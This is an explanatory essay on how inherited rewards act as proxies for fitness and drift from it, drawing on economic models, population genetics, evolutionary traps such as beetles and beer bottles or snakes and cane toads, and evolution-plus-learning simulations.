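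Samuelson and Swinkels show that improving the animal's judgement would not remove the need for tastes. Their model assumes that the animal interprets every signal with the same rule, and even the best such rule leaves errors for tastes to correct. They admit that a single rule is unrealistic but think any real animal's rules must be coarse compared with the variety of situations it meets. A taste also evolves much more easily than a belief. If people who like carrots a little more leave a few more descendants, the liking can spread, however complicated the chain from carrots to grandchildren. Evolving innate knowledge of vitamin A and all its effects would take far more trial and error. Nor could a person discover the link between one nutrient and healthy births quickly enough for it to be useful.

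In Rayo and Robson's model, the best inherited utility function can be the number of offspring plus a bonus for the action itself. The bonus reflects information the individual lacks. They mention evidence that people like the smell of mates with compatible immune systems, a preference that helps their children even if the parents know nothing about immune systems. A person with such a utility function would give up some expected offspring for more food.

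### What a genome can point to

In the economic models, selection can attach utility to anything, but a real genome has to build a circuit that detects the thing and then triggers the reward. Alex Turner (2022), in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, argues that this is feasible for sensations and nearly impossible for abstract ideas. Taste receptors are in the same place in every body, so genes can connect the ones for sugar to a reward. Turner thinks that genes could also connect a detector for cute faces to the cells that carry signals out of the retina. But each brain forms an idea such as death from experience, probably in the cortex, so the genome can't specify in advance which cells will represent it.

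Turner, an AI alignment researcher, reached this conclusion by thinking about how to train an AI system to value trees. The system will form an internal representation of trees as it learns, but its designers can't write a program beforehand to find it. Turner thinks the same obstacle prevents the genome from encoding a circuit that detects when someone is thinking about their family or about cheating on a partner. He relates the argument to an essay by Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, on why social instincts run into the "symbol grounding problem", the difficulty of connecting an internal symbol to the thing in the world it stands for.

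Fitness is even harder to build into a brain as a goal than avoiding death. Hamilton worked out inclusive fitness in the 1960s, so for nearly all of human history nobody had the concept. The idea of having children is far older, but each person still has to learn it.

Evolution could get around this obstacle if concepts formed in roughly the same place in everyone's brain, but Turner replies that people blind from birth develop very different functional areas. If caring about others depended on a circuit that detected the concept of a person in the usual place, these people would lack whatever that circuit supplies. He does not rule out that evolution found another method. He once put the chance that the genome can access several interesting mental events at 8 per cent, and later lowered it to 3 per cent.

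A critical review posted under the essay describes a different route. Animals had circuits for fear, hunger and other bodily states long before they had a cortex, and the newer areas learn partly by predicting what those circuits will do. The thought of a dangerous-looking man with a weapon sets off the old fear response, so the genome can influence a learned idea without specifying where the brain stores it. Turner agreed that the essay should have discussed this and thought some of it probably happens, but asked for evidence that it reaches abstract concepts. If the reviewer is right, inherited fears and appetites can spread to many learned ideas, but they would still spread from bodily signals, none of which measures how many descendants a person will have.

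*The heritability of human values* criticises Turner's broader theory using behaviour genetics. One commenter on the essay guessed that the innate reward circuitry might take thousands of lines of code to describe, while everything an adult likes and wants might take millions or billions.

### The best reward for a limited learner

Delay, scarce offspring and poor information all suggest that a learner could end up fitter if it were rewarded for something other than fitness. Singh and colleagues tested this in simulations. Their candidate reward functions included fitness-based ones, so the best candidate could never do worse than those. The experiments show how much better it can do, and why.

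The simulation with food and water showed that rewards can need careful balancing. In the best reward function, a hungry agent received −0.05 per step when it was also thirsty and −0.01 when it was not. That difference of 0.04 worked better than larger or smaller ones. Some other reward functions kept the agent free of thirst for far more of the time, but they made drinking so attractive that the agent didn't eat often enough.

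Another of their environments had two boxes in corners of the same kind of grid, and fitness was the number of times the agent ate. A closed box held food. After opening it, the agent had one time step to eat before the food escaped, and the box then stayed open for ten steps on average. In one version of the experiment, agents lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first 10,000, so an agent couldn't raise its fitness during the first half of its life.

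The researchers searched 54,000 reward functions. The best one for this version gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise, which made opening boxes slightly attractive even when they were empty. Agents with this reward played with boxes in their youth, so when the food arrived they already knew where the boxes were and how to open them. Agents with a fitness-based reward started learning this only then. The agents that had played also ran back and forth between the two boxes, which got them more food than waiting beside one, as the others mostly did.

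The largest difference came from a simulated bird looking for worms. Its world had nine squares in three dead-end corridors, with a single worm at the end of one corridor. The bird could perceive the worm only when standing on the same square. When it ate the worm, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The bird learned a model of its world from experience and used it to plan. But it had no memory of which corridors it had just checked, so its model kept predicting worms in places where it had found them before.

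Singh and colleagues let the reward combine two things, eating and novelty. The novelty part was

1 − 1/c

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. Repeating an action at once earns nothing, and an action the bird hasn't taken for 100 steps earns 0.99. Over lifetimes of 10,000 steps, averaged over 200 runs, the results were:

| Reward | Worms eaten |
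|---|---|
| Eating only (fitness-based) | 1.1 |
| None, so the bird moves at random | 60.5 |
| Best mixture of eating and novelty | 408.7 |

A bird that cared only about eating worms typically got stuck where its model wrongly predicted a worm, and it did far worse than a bird that cared about nothing. The best mixture of novelty and eating gave novelty nearly seven times as much weight.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, then varied the bird's limitation. The bird could see the worm from anywhere, but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead, from zero to nine. Reaching the worm never required looking more than eight steps ahead. A bird that couldn't plan at all moved randomly under any reward. For a bird that could plan eight steps or more, no other reward improved on the fitness-based one. At intermediate depths, a bonus for novelty helped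 a great deal, sometimes as much as two extra steps of planning.

They also repeated the invisible-worm experiment over much longer runs and added a bird that kept track of where the worm might be. The forgetful bird with the best mixture caught about 65 per cent as many worms as the one that kept track.

The researchers chose the ingredients of these rewards, including novelty, because they expected them to help. Simulations in which the rewards themselves evolve are a separate test. But the experiments establish that giving a limited learner the designer's own goal can be a serious mistake. Sorg and colleagues conclude that because artificial agents usually have limits, their goals should often differ from their designers' goals, in ways that depend on those limits.

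A proxy can be the best available design for one learner in one environment and lead to failure when either changes. For example, a novelty bonus suits a bird that can't remember where it has looked, in a world where worms keep moving. If worms always came back in the same corridor, the bonus would keep drawing the bird away from its food. If the bird's memory or planning improved, it would go on exploring needlessly until selection weakened the bonus.

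### Sweetness in two environments

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how the same proxy can succeed and then fail. Suppose that an ape's fitness depends on the grams of sugar it eats in a day, s:

fitness = s − s²/100

Eating more sugar increases the ape's fitness up to 50 grams and reduces it beyond that. Above 100 grams, the ape is less fit than if it had eaten none. But its innate reward is sweetness, which keeps rising with the amount of sugar it eats.

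In the forest, sweet fruit is hard to find. An ape that learns slowly gets 20 grams of sugar a day, while one that learns fast gets 40 because it remembers which trees are in season. Then people build a town nearby and throw away sugary food. The slow learner now gets 60 grams a day, and the fast learner gets 120.

| | Forest: sugar | Forest: fitness | Town: sugar | Town: fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
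| Slow learner | 20 g | 16 | 60 g | 24 |
| Fast learner | 40 g | 24 | 120 g | −24 |

In the forest, ranking the available diets by sweetness gives the same order as ranking them by fitness. An ape that seeks sweetness does as well there as one that seeks fitness, and selection favours both the taste for sugar and the ability to find it. In the town, the fast learner's skill at finding sugar harms its fitness, while the slow learner does better than it did in the forest.

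An appetite that switched off at 50 grams would prevent the damage. But no ape in the forest ever ate 50 grams, so the switch would not have affected reproduction, and selection could not have favoured it. If the switch had any drawback, selection would have removed it. Real appetites are more complicated, since apes and people do get full, but their appetites also evolved only under the conditions their ancestors met.

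### From innate reward to learned values

Most of what people work for is not innately rewarding. Rayo and Robson give money as the clearest example of something people want only for what it gets them. Researchers once thought brain scans couldn't distinguish the response to money from the response to sex, but a later study Rayo and Robson cite found subtle differences.

In the simple learning rule described earlier, a learned value is a prediction of innate reward, so the two differ only while the prediction is wrong. People also make plans about their own rewards. Samuelson and Swinkels describe hosts who put the cashews away so that nobody spoils their dinner. The hosts would most like to have no cashews in sight, but once the bowl is on the table, they would rather eat than resist.

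Samuelson and Swinkels argue that selection could favour urges that conflict with a person's beliefs. A hunter who believes that a trip is too dangerous is often right, because he can observe the weather and the tracks. He is less reliable when he believes that food will stay plentiful, since famine can follow many good years. It therefore helps if he has an extra urge to eat meat that is already in front of him. This urge can override his belief about next year's food without also sending him on dangerous hunts. In their model, the urge comes from a loss of utility when he leaves visible food uneaten. But someone who can foresee the urge can also avoid it by putting the food out of sight.

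The utility that drives a choice can also differ from what the person feels afterwards. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utility*, start from psychologists' reports that people routinely overestimate how much they will enjoy what they choose. They argue that this overestimation too may solve a design problem, because it reduces a conflict that arises when utility adapts to experience.

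Drugs make the gap between reward and values easier to see. Imagine a woman who has never taken heroin but believes that it would feel better than anything she has known, and that she would crave it afterwards. She refuses it because she judges that future by what she cares about now. She loves her children and her work, and she expects that the craving would make her neglect both. If her values were only forecasts of innate reward, the pleasure would count strongly in favour of taking the drug.

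A simpler possible explanation for her refusal is that she expects withdrawal, illness and debt to outweigh the pleasure, in which case refusing brings her more innate reward over her lifetime. We could tell the two explanations apart by offering her a safe, free supply for life. If she still refuses, she isn't trying to maximise innate reward, however well she can predict it.

Her refusal probably helps her fitness, since addiction makes it harder to raise children. Here her learned values serve reproduction better than her innate reward would. But the same ability to plan around a reward could lead her to put her work before having more children.

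While a person abstains from heroin, the learning rule doesn't correct her values, because it updates a value only when she receives a reward, and she never receives the reward from heroin. If she took it repeatedly, her values would probably shift towards it. She doesn't start because she foresees that change.

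## When does the learner drift, and when can selection pull it back?

A learner drifts from fitness when the link between its proxy and fitness changes faster than selection can revise the proxy. The ape in town ate too much sugar because the town appeared within its lifetime. If sugary food had become common over a million years instead, apes with a weaker taste for it would have left slightly more young at every stage, and the taste could have weakened as the diet changed.

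Population geneticists have modelled this race to work out how fast an environment can change before the populations in it die out. Michael Lynch and Russell Lande published the model in 1993, and Reinhard Bürger and Lynch developed it further in 1995.

### The moving optimum

Suppose that a trait has one best value for fitness, and that this value moves by a fixed amount, k, every generation. Selection moves the population's average towards the best value and closes a fraction, s, of the gap each time. (Both letters had other meanings in earlier formulas.) The gap is the lag, and it follows this rule:

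new lag = (1 − s) × old lag + k

A perfectly adapted population falls behind at first, because selection on it is weak while the gap is small. As the gap widens, selection gets stronger. The lag stops growing when selection recovers as much ground in a generation as the best value gains, so that s × lag = k, or

steady lag = k / s

From then on, the population evolves exactly as fast as its environment changes, but always the same distance behind. Bürger and Krall (2004), in *Quantitative-Genetic Models and Changing Environments*, give the fraction as

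s = VG / (VG + VS)

VG is the trait's genetic variance, the inherited variation that selection can act on. VS is the width of selection, which is large when a trait can be far from its best value without much loss of fitness. If VG is 1 and VS is 20, then s is 1/21, or about 0.05. One unit is the standard deviation of the trait's non-genetic variation. An animal one unit from the best value loses about 3 per cent of its fitness, and one five units away loses about half.

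The population's average fitness, compared with that of a population with no lag, is exp(−lag² / (2 × (VG + VS))). For three speeds of change, this gives:

| Movement per generation, k | Steady lag | Average fitness compared with no lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.21 | 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 2.1 | 90% |
| 1 | 21 | 0.003% |

Going from the first row to the second, the environment changes ten times as fast and the loss of fitness grows about a hundredfold. The third row is hypothetical, since no population would last long enough to fall 21 units behind. If each adult produces b young before selection acts on them, the fastest change that the population can survive is

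k_crit ≈ VG × √(2 ln b / VS)

With two young per adult, this is about 0.26. When k is 1, the population starts to shrink after about six generations. If the model starts with 1,000 animals, one or two are left in generation 14, when the lag is about 10. A real population would probably die out sooner, because small populations lose genetic variance.

Selection continues during the collapse. Kopp and Matuszewski (2013), in *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits*, point out that such a population usually has enough genetic variation until it is close to extinction. It dies out because even its best-adapted members do badly. Variants that do slightly better still spread, but too few young survive to maintain the population.

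Weak selection can be more dangerous than strong selection. If VS is 100 instead of 20, each unit of error reduces fitness less, but at k = 0.1 the best value gets 10 units ahead instead of 2 before selection is strong enough to move the population as fast as the best value moves. The population then loses 40 per cent of its fitness instead of 10. Kopp and Matuszewski call this a "slippery slope", but add that populations under weak selection tend to have more genetic variance, which may compensate.

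Biologists use this model for traits such as body size. Applying it to an inherited drive, such as a taste for sweetness, is only an illustration. Nobody knows how fast the best strength of such a drive changes, and the drive's effect on fitness depends on everything the animal learns to do to satisfy it, which one smooth curve can't represent.

### How fast can selection follow?

Bürger and Lynch concluded that most populations can keep up with a change of at most about a tenth of a standard deviation of the trait per generation. Pagel, Gardner and Meade (2025) put the limit lower in *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change*. They simulated 120,000 populations with characteristics based largely on measurements of real ones. Only about 5 per cent kept up for the full 240,000 generations. In a typical surviving population, the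 trait changed by 3 per cent of a standard deviation per generation, or 2 per cent after allowing for the survivors' unusually high mutation rates. At 3 per cent, a change of one standard deviation takes 33 generations, or about 800 years for humans.

Selection can go faster for a while. Laboratory fruit flies have changed by about 0.2 standard deviations per generation for 75 to 90 generations. But Pagel and colleagues note that experimenters in such studies typically remove 80 to 95 per cent of the animals in each generation and then bring the population back to its starting size.

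Great tits in the Netherlands use temperature as a cue, laying earlier in warm springs. This helps them have chicks when the caterpillars the chicks need are most abundant. Kopp and Matuszewski describe a study by Phillip Gienapp and colleagues, who predicted that global warming would make temperature a less reliable guide to the caterpillar peak. They predicted that even in a mild climate scenario, the best laying date would move almost as fast as the population could follow.

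*Adaptive responses of animals to climate change are most likely insufficient* applies the same model to many wild populations. It found that selection on the timing of events such as breeding stayed about equally strong over the years. Selection would weaken if a population were catching up, so this result fits a constant lag.

After a single abrupt change, a population with s = 0.05 closes half the gap in 14 generations and nine-tenths of it in 47, provided it survives the first few. The fitness lost to a lag can also rise abruptly. *Failure of the fittest* (2026) models asexual organisms and finds that average fitness drops suddenly once the best-adapted type disappears from the population, because no organism is then at the optimum.

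### Change that the learners cause

Learning can make a change in the environment easier to survive. Kopp and Matuszewski explain that when individuals adjust within their lifetimes, the population has to adapt through selection only to the change that remains. If learning covers 80 per cent of a change of 1 unit per generation, the remaining 0.2 units are below the critical rate, and a population that would have died out survives.

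This assumes that learning moves behaviour towards what is best for fitness. But learners also alter their surroundings and find new things to do, and they keep doing whatever they find rewarding. Chevin (2024), in *Moving optimum*, distinguishes selection that a population imposes on itself from selection caused by outside changes in the environment. Trees that shade one another impose selection on themselves, but each increase in their height requires a genetic change, so shading can't increase much faster than selection can respond. An animal that invents a new way to get sugar can change its diet in an afternoon, without any genetic change.

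A simple formula shows the difference. Let n be the number of new options that the learners find each year, a the average amount by which each one moves the best value of an inherited drive, and T the length of a generation in years. Then

k = a × n × T

and the steady lag is a × n × T / s. If a generation lasts ten years and the learners find ten options a year, each moving the best value by 0.001, then k is 0.1 and the population can cope. If they learn to find options ten times as fast, k becomes 1. Selection still closes only a twentieth of the gap per generation. With change from outside, k doesn't depend on the learners at all: the climate doesn't warm faster because the birds have become cleverer.

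The formula assumes a constant rate of discovery. If each discovery makes the next one easier, or if learners copy discoveries from one another, n rises and the lag may never settle. Learners also push their environment towards what rewards them. A storm may make food more or less sweet, but apes that could refine sugar would make it sweeter, because sweetness rewards them.

Discoveries can also increase the number of young that survive, as farming did for humans. The lag model leaves this out because it holds b constant. A species may therefore become more numerous while its drives get further from the values that would be best for fitness, so population growth doesn't rule out drift. Attributing a decline, such as the fall in human birth rates, to drift requires evidence about its causes.

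### Evolutionary traps

In 1983, the biologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz described male jewel beetles in Western Australia trying to mate with beer bottles. KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013) recounts how the two men put four empty bottles on open ground. Within 30 minutes, two of the bottles had attracted beetles, and a total of six males mounted them. None left until the researchers removed it. They also saw a beetle stay on its bottle while ants bit its genitals.

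Female jewel beetles are large, golden brown and covered in dimples. The bottles were larger, also golden brown, and had small bumps near the base. In the beetles' past, a male that approached any big, brown, bumpy object nearly always found a female. Males never met anything too big to be a female, so selection could not have favoured a limit on size, just as it could not have favoured a limit on the forest apes' appetite for sugar.

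A supernormal stimulus is an artificial object that triggers an inherited response more strongly than the natural object does. The bottles are a popular example, although the four-bottle trial did not compare them with real females. In Live Science's *Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles*, Gwynne explains that males, rather than females, make this mistake because sperm takes little energy to produce. A male normally loses little from a wasted mating, so selection for telling females apart from other objects is weak. But Rentz recalls that ants dragged males off the bottles and that pieces of many beetles lay beside the more attractive bottles.

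*Ecological and evolutionary traps* (Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman, 2002) describes such cases in general terms. An animal relies on a cue that used to accompany survival or reproduction, people suddenly change the environment, and the same response now does harm. If the cue guides habitat choice, biologists call the result an ecological trap. In the worst traps, according to Robertson and Blumstein (2019), animals prefer the option with the lowest fitness.

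Traps are common. National Geographic (2013) illustrates a review of them by Bruce Robertson, Jennifer Rehage and Andrew Sih with a Cuban tree frog that swallowed a Christmas light. *Comparative cognition for conservationists* explains that fish, turtles and seabirds eat plastic waste because its colour, shape and movement resemble those of prey.

These mistakes need little or no learning, but learning can also lead an animal into a trap. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* (2019) describes gannets that learned to follow fishing boats and eat the discarded fish, which are easy to get but unsuitable for their chicks. To escape the trap, a gannet would have to learn to avoid food that rewards it every time.

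*Color polarization vision mediates the strength of an evolutionary trap* argues that natural selection should eliminate traps quickly because they harm animals so much, and cites city moths that have evolved a weaker attraction to light. But it adds that a trap can last even while a population collapses if the response is "canalised", meaning that development produces it in nearly every individual. Many water insects find ponds by the polarised light that water reflects, and they lay their eggs on asphalt because it reflects light in a similar way. If every insect responds this way, there is no variation for selection to act on.

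The kind of change also matters. *How the type of anthropogenic change alters the consequences of ecological traps* uses a model based on the Price equation to compare two ways people create bad habitat. In the model, damaging a place that animals already prefer is more likely to cause extinction than adding a new place that attracts them. The model also suggests that rapid evolution could save many populations. In other cases, people have removed the trap. KUNC reports that breweries replaced the bumps on their bottles with smooth glass and the beetles lost interest, so they escaped without any change in what attracted them.

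Humans build most of these traps, and some researchers think we have caught ourselves in others. *Evolution of the polycrisis* extends the concept to people, citing the overconsumption of sugar as one example. *Evolution and sustainability* reports 14 types of trap, which often reinforce one another. In these cases the learners themselves create the environment that harms them, but the harms described include declining well-being and unsustainable societies, which need not reduce anyone's number of descendants.

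### Black snakes and cane toads

People brought cane toads to Australia in 1935. The toads contain a heart poison that Australian predators had never encountered, and a red-bellied black snake that eats a large toad is likely to die. Phillips and Shine (2006), in *An invasive species induces rapid adaptive change in a native predator*, collected 12 black snakes from areas where toads had lived for 40 to 60 years and 12 from areas that toads had not reached. They cut out the toads' largest poison glands, then offered each snake a dead frog and a dead toad a few days apart. All 24 snakes ate the frog. Six of the snakes from toad-free areas also ate the toad, but none of the snakes from areas with toads did.

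The snakes in toad areas might have learned from a bad experience. To check, the researchers gave 16 snakes from toad-free areas a mouse or a lizard laced with toad poison, at about two-thirds of the dose that would kill half of them. The snakes were just as willing to eat the same prey afterwards.

Phillips and Shine also found that the poison slowed the swimming of snakes from toad areas less than that of snakes from toad-free areas, and that this resistance was greater where toads had been present longer. Captive snakes given repeated small doses did not develop resistance. A generation of black snakes lasts about three years, so the population had changed in fewer than 23 generations.

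The samples were small. If one wild snake in five still ate toads, a sample of 12 would include none of them about 7 per cent of the time. The snakes in toad areas may have evolved to learn better from one bad meal, rather than to dislike toads from birth. Either way, selection changed what these snakes eat, helped by the fact that eating a large toad was usually fatal. Half of the snakes from toad-free areas already refused toads, so there was also plenty of variation from the start.

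*Choose your meals carefully* found something similar in monitor lizards. About 40 per cent of those that had never met toads refused to eat them, and the willingness to eat them vanished soon after toads arrived. But populations don't always recover. Pettit, Crowther and colleagues (2021), in *Divergent long-term impacts of lethally toxic cane toads*, counted two species of large monitor at 45 sites. One had collapsed and showed no sign of recovery at most sites, including some where toads had been present for up to 80 years. The other was largely unaffected, perhaps because it had more alternative food.

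### What limits drift

Selection acts just as strongly against an inherited taste that makes an animal infertile as against one that kills it before it breeds, however fast the animal learns. The further a population drifts, the harder selection pulls it back, as long as heritable differences remain and enough animals survive.

A bird gets no signal from infertility, but an animal that feels sick after a meal can learn to avoid that food. Conservationists have used this kind of learning to protect Australia's freshwater crocodiles from cane toads, which have cut some crocodile populations by more than 70 per cent. For *Taste aversion training can educate free-ranging crocodiles against toxic invaders*, Ward-Fear, Bruny and colleagues (2024) put out 2,395 toad carcasses after removing the poison and adding a chemical that causes nausea. Wild crocodiles quickly learned to refuse the toads but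 went on eating chicken.

The researchers corrected a bad cue by pairing it with an innate penalty that the crocodiles felt soon after eating and survived. Without such help, a predator may die from the first large toad it eats. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* lists other conditions under which learning fails. A frog may lay her eggs in a pond that now dries out too early, but she can't learn from the mistake because she leaves before the tadpoles die. Some choices come only once in a lifetime, and some cues trigger such a strong fixed response that the animal never learns anything else about them.

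Selection can also improve the learner. *Evolutionary Responses to Invasion* found that fish from waters with cane toads learned to avoid a threat better than fish of the same kind from elsewhere. Even a better learner still needs some unpleasant signal to learn from.

Pain, one of the examples in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, is a clear case of a signal that learning can't easily switch off. If an animal could learn not to feel a burn, doing so would be the quickest way to reduce the pain, and the animal would leave its foot in the fire. People born unable to feel pain often injure themselves badly without noticing.

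Pain is a proxy too, but injury has reduced fitness in almost every environment that animals have lived in. The link between pain and fitness has therefore changed very slowly, and a fixed signal works well. When such a link changes quickly, as it did for the beetles' attraction to brown, bumpy objects, an animal with a fixed signal keeps following it even when doing so reduces its fitness.

Even pain does not always stop harmful behaviour. The beetle stayed on the bottle despite the ants' bites, whatever those felt like. A marathon runner may carry on with a broken bone in her foot because she has trained for a year and wants to finish. Humans have also invented drugs that block pain. Anaesthetic allows a patient to have an operation that saves his life, but an injured athlete who takes a painkiller can make the injury worse.

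## What happens when evolution and learning are simulated together?

Simulated animals can evolve for thousands of generations. The experiment in which fruit flies learned to avoid quinine ran for 51, which is long by biological standards. In a simulation, researchers can also switch off learning or selection to see what each contributes. They can read an agent's inherited goals directly, which isn't possible with a real animal, and compare them with what helps the agent reproduce.

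### Learning as a guide to selection

In 1896 the psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed that learning could influence evolution even though offspring don't inherit what their parents learned. Suppose some birds can learn to crack a new kind of nut. They survive where others starve, and their offspring can learn it too. Any born with part of the skill need less practice and do better still. After many generations, the birds may crack nuts without practising at all. Biologists use the term "Baldwin effect" for this process, in which ordinary selection makes a learned behaviour innate.

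*How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) simulated an extreme case, in which only one of the 1,048,576 ways of setting the 20 possible connections in an organism's neural network makes it fitter. Each connection has its own gene, which either fixes the connection as present or absent, or leaves a switch for the organism to set by learning. The organism learns only by trying random settings of its switches, and it stops if it finds the right combination. It gets up to 1,000 tries, according to *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* (Mitchell and Forrest, 1993). Organisms that need fewer tries are fitter.

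An organism with ten correct genes and ten switches has about a 62 per cent chance of succeeding within 1,000 guesses. If one gene fixes a connection wrongly, the organism can never succeed. Without learning, an organism with 19 correct genes is no fitter than one with none, so selection cannot favour any organism until one has all 20 right. Learning lets fitness rise step by step, because replacing a switch with a correct gene halves the average number of guesses needed.

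The populations that could learn solved the problem after producing far fewer than a million organisms, while those that could not learn never solved it. Even if a non-learning population had produced a perfect organism, it would have gained little, because sex would have mixed that organism's genes with a partner's and probably broken up the combination. Hinton and Nowlan estimate that a perfect organism would have left fewer than one perfect offspring on average.

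Fontanari and Santos dispute this interpretation in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect* (2017). They argue that the simulation showed how easily selection favours the ability to learn, which is different from a learned behaviour becoming innate. Consistent with their criticism, selection hardly acted on the last few switches. An organism with three switches needs only eight guesses on average, so it does almost as well as one with none. Researchers call this the hiding effect, in which learning makes up for what the genes lack, so organisms with worse genes leave nearly as many offspring.

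Hinton and Nowlan's learners recognised the right combination as soon as they found it, so they could not drift from evolution's objective. Hinton and Nowlan acknowledge in a footnote that this ability would have to evolve first. Batali and Grundy point out in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* (1996) that the experimenters had done the evaluating themselves. To study drift, researchers needed agents whose goals could differ from evolution's objective.

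### A world with inherited goals

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, simulated agents that both evolve and learn. The agents live on a grid with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid, trees to hide in and walls to bump into. An agent with enough energy can reproduce by cloning itself or by combining its genes with a neighbour's. Mitchell and Forrest explain that an agent's fitness in this world depends on how it lives and how often it reproduces, rather than on a formula.

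Every agent has two neural networks. The evaluation network takes in the agent's surroundings and the state of its body, and produces a number for how good the situation is. The agent inherits this network, which never changes during its life, so it works as an innate reward. The action network chooses which way to move. The agent inherits its starting connections, but learning then changes them, using the signal

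reward = evaluation now − evaluation one step earlier

If the number is positive, the agent becomes more likely to make the same move in a similar situation. If an agent's evaluation network rates being near plants or carnivores highly, the agent will learn to approach them. Agents that learn to approach carnivores will probably die young, and only this selection keeps the goals sensible.

Ackley and Littman compared how long populations lasted before they became extinct. Mitchell and Forrest report that populations with both learning and evolution lasted longest. Those with learning alone came close behind, and those with evolution alone died out much sooner. But the original paper gave no statistical tests and left out details such as the learning rates. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, therefore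 rebuilt the world with open-source code. They ran 4,000 trials of each type, stopping each trial after 2,000 time steps, and also tested agents controlled by short lists of adjustable rules instead of neural networks. The average survival times of the populations, in time steps, were:

| | Neural networks | Lists of rules |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 1,277 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 1,149 |
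| Evolution only | 837 | 1,013 |

The order is the same as in the original experiment, but evolution helped less than one might expect. Neural networks that only evolved didn't last as long as networks with fixed connections that neither learned nor evolved (905 steps on average), or even agents that walked at random (864). Adding evolution to a learning network gained 61 steps, while replacing the networks with rules gained 202. These runs were short, though, and evolution may need longer to be useful. Some populations were still alive at the cut-off, including 12 per cent of those whose networks both learned and evolved, so the averages understate how long they would have lasted.

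Early in Ackley and Littman's longer runs, the genes that made agents value food were nearly the same throughout the population, while the genes for their initial behaviour varied. Later, this pattern reversed. Ackley and Littman argued that the first agents had to value food in order to learn to approach it, but that valuing it mattered less once agents approached it from birth. Mitchell and Forrest describe this as a version of the Baldwin effect, but caution that nobody had fully analysed it or measured its strength.

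### How good instincts protect bad goals

Ackley and Littman also reported an effect they called shielding, in which good inherited behaviour protects faulty inherited goals from selection.

Suppose an agent is born with a strong tendency to walk towards plants and eat them, but a mutation makes its evaluation network rate plants as slightly bad. Through learning, each meal slightly weakens the tendency, but the agent dies of old age before it stops eating. It leaves as many offspring as its neighbours do, and its offspring inherit the mutation. If more such mutations build up, most of the population may eventually have evaluation networks that rate plants as bad, even though the agents live on them.

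The protection works only while learning is slow compared with a lifetime. If the agents lived ten times as long, or learned ten times as fast, the dislike would have time to override the instinct and they would starve. A shielded population can therefore seem well adapted until its members start to learn more. The mismatch in the beetles and the ape in town arose because their surroundings changed, but shielding can produce one even in an unchanging world, because selection has stopped maintaining the goals.

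Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo did not test this. Their trials lasted 2,000 time steps, while the earlier work had reported shielding over more than 3 million.

### Rewards that are wrong in useful ways

An animal's senses give it a great deal of information, but little of it directly indicates how well the animal is doing. The survey *Learning and evolution* suggests that evolution may be able to turn this information into signals that guide learning. This was fairly easy in Ackley and Littman's simulation, because the evaluation network received the agent's health and energy as inputs. It was harder in Batali and Grundy's simulation, where agents moved between 16 numbered states that each added 1, 0 or −1 to fitness. An agent could take four actions in each state, and it perceived the state's number but never its effect on fitness. An inherited network rated each new state, and the agent learned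 from the ratings.

Batali and Grundy bred populations of 60 agents and repeated each experiment ten times. They used several agent designs. In one, which we can call "direct", a network chose actions, and a good rating made an action more likely while a bad rating made it less likely. "Predicting" agents estimated the rating each action would lead to and usually took the action with the highest estimate.

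The evolved ratings only partly matched fitness. Among direct agents, the correlation between the two (1 would be a perfect match) rose to just over 0.7 in the most favourable of three worlds and levelled off near 0.25 in the least favourable.

Some of the errors helped. One direct agent from generation 200 gave high ratings to three states that did nothing for its fitness. From state 12 it could reach no good state, and two of its four actions led to a harmful one. Because it overrated the neutral state 14, it learned to go there and avoided the harm. The learning rule treated every outcome as either a success or a failure, so the agent could not learn that a neutral outcome was acceptable. As with the novelty bonus for the forgetful bird, the best reward depended on the learner's limitations.

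Agents of a third design learned a model of their world and used it to choose actions. Over the generations, these agents became fitter but their models became slightly less accurate, even though learning trained the models on what actually happened. In one agent, the model merged 16 states into eight. The two states in each merged pair had the same effect on fitness, so merging them left the agent with less to learn.

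The experiments also produced a clear Baldwin effect. In one world, predicting agents born in generation 400 performed better before any learning than those born in generation 20 did after 100 rounds of learning.

To test how much agents relied on inherited behaviour, Batali and Grundy ran a version in which every agent started life behaving randomly and could inherit only its ratings. Both direct and predicting agents did worse. But the predicting agents' ratings matched fitness more closely than when they could also inherit good behaviour, as expected if inherited behaviour had been shielding bad ratings from selection. The direct agents' ratings were about as accurate as before, so only one of the two designs provides evidence of shielding.

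### More learning in each generation

Batali and Grundy also varied how much agents learned before selection acted. In each round of learning, an agent acted once in every state, so 100 rounds meant 1,600 actions per generation and 500 rounds meant 8,000. This table gives the average fitness in generation 200, where the highest possible score for a single action is 1:

| World | Agents | No learning | 100 rounds | 500 rounds |
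|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-world | Direct | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Small-world | Predicting | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Count-flip | Direct | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Count-flip | Predicting | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mod-inc | Direct | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Mod-inc | Predicting | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.43 |

Learning clearly helped direct agents in small-world, where the effect of an action and the value of a state were each fairly simple to learn. In count-flip and mod-inc, predicting agents did worse the more they learned. Mistakes made while learning counted against their fitness, but agents with 500 rounds had more time to benefit after their early mistakes than agents with 100, and still did worse. This is probably because they inherited good behaviour and then learned to follow inaccurate ratings instead.

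The predicting agents' ratings became more accurate with longer learning. After 100 rounds, their ratings had almost no correlation with fitness in count-flip and mod-inc. After 500 rounds, the correlation was positive in all three worlds. Longer learning probably gave bad ratings more influence over behaviour, so selection acted more strongly against them. The direct agents' ratings did not become more accurate with extra learning.

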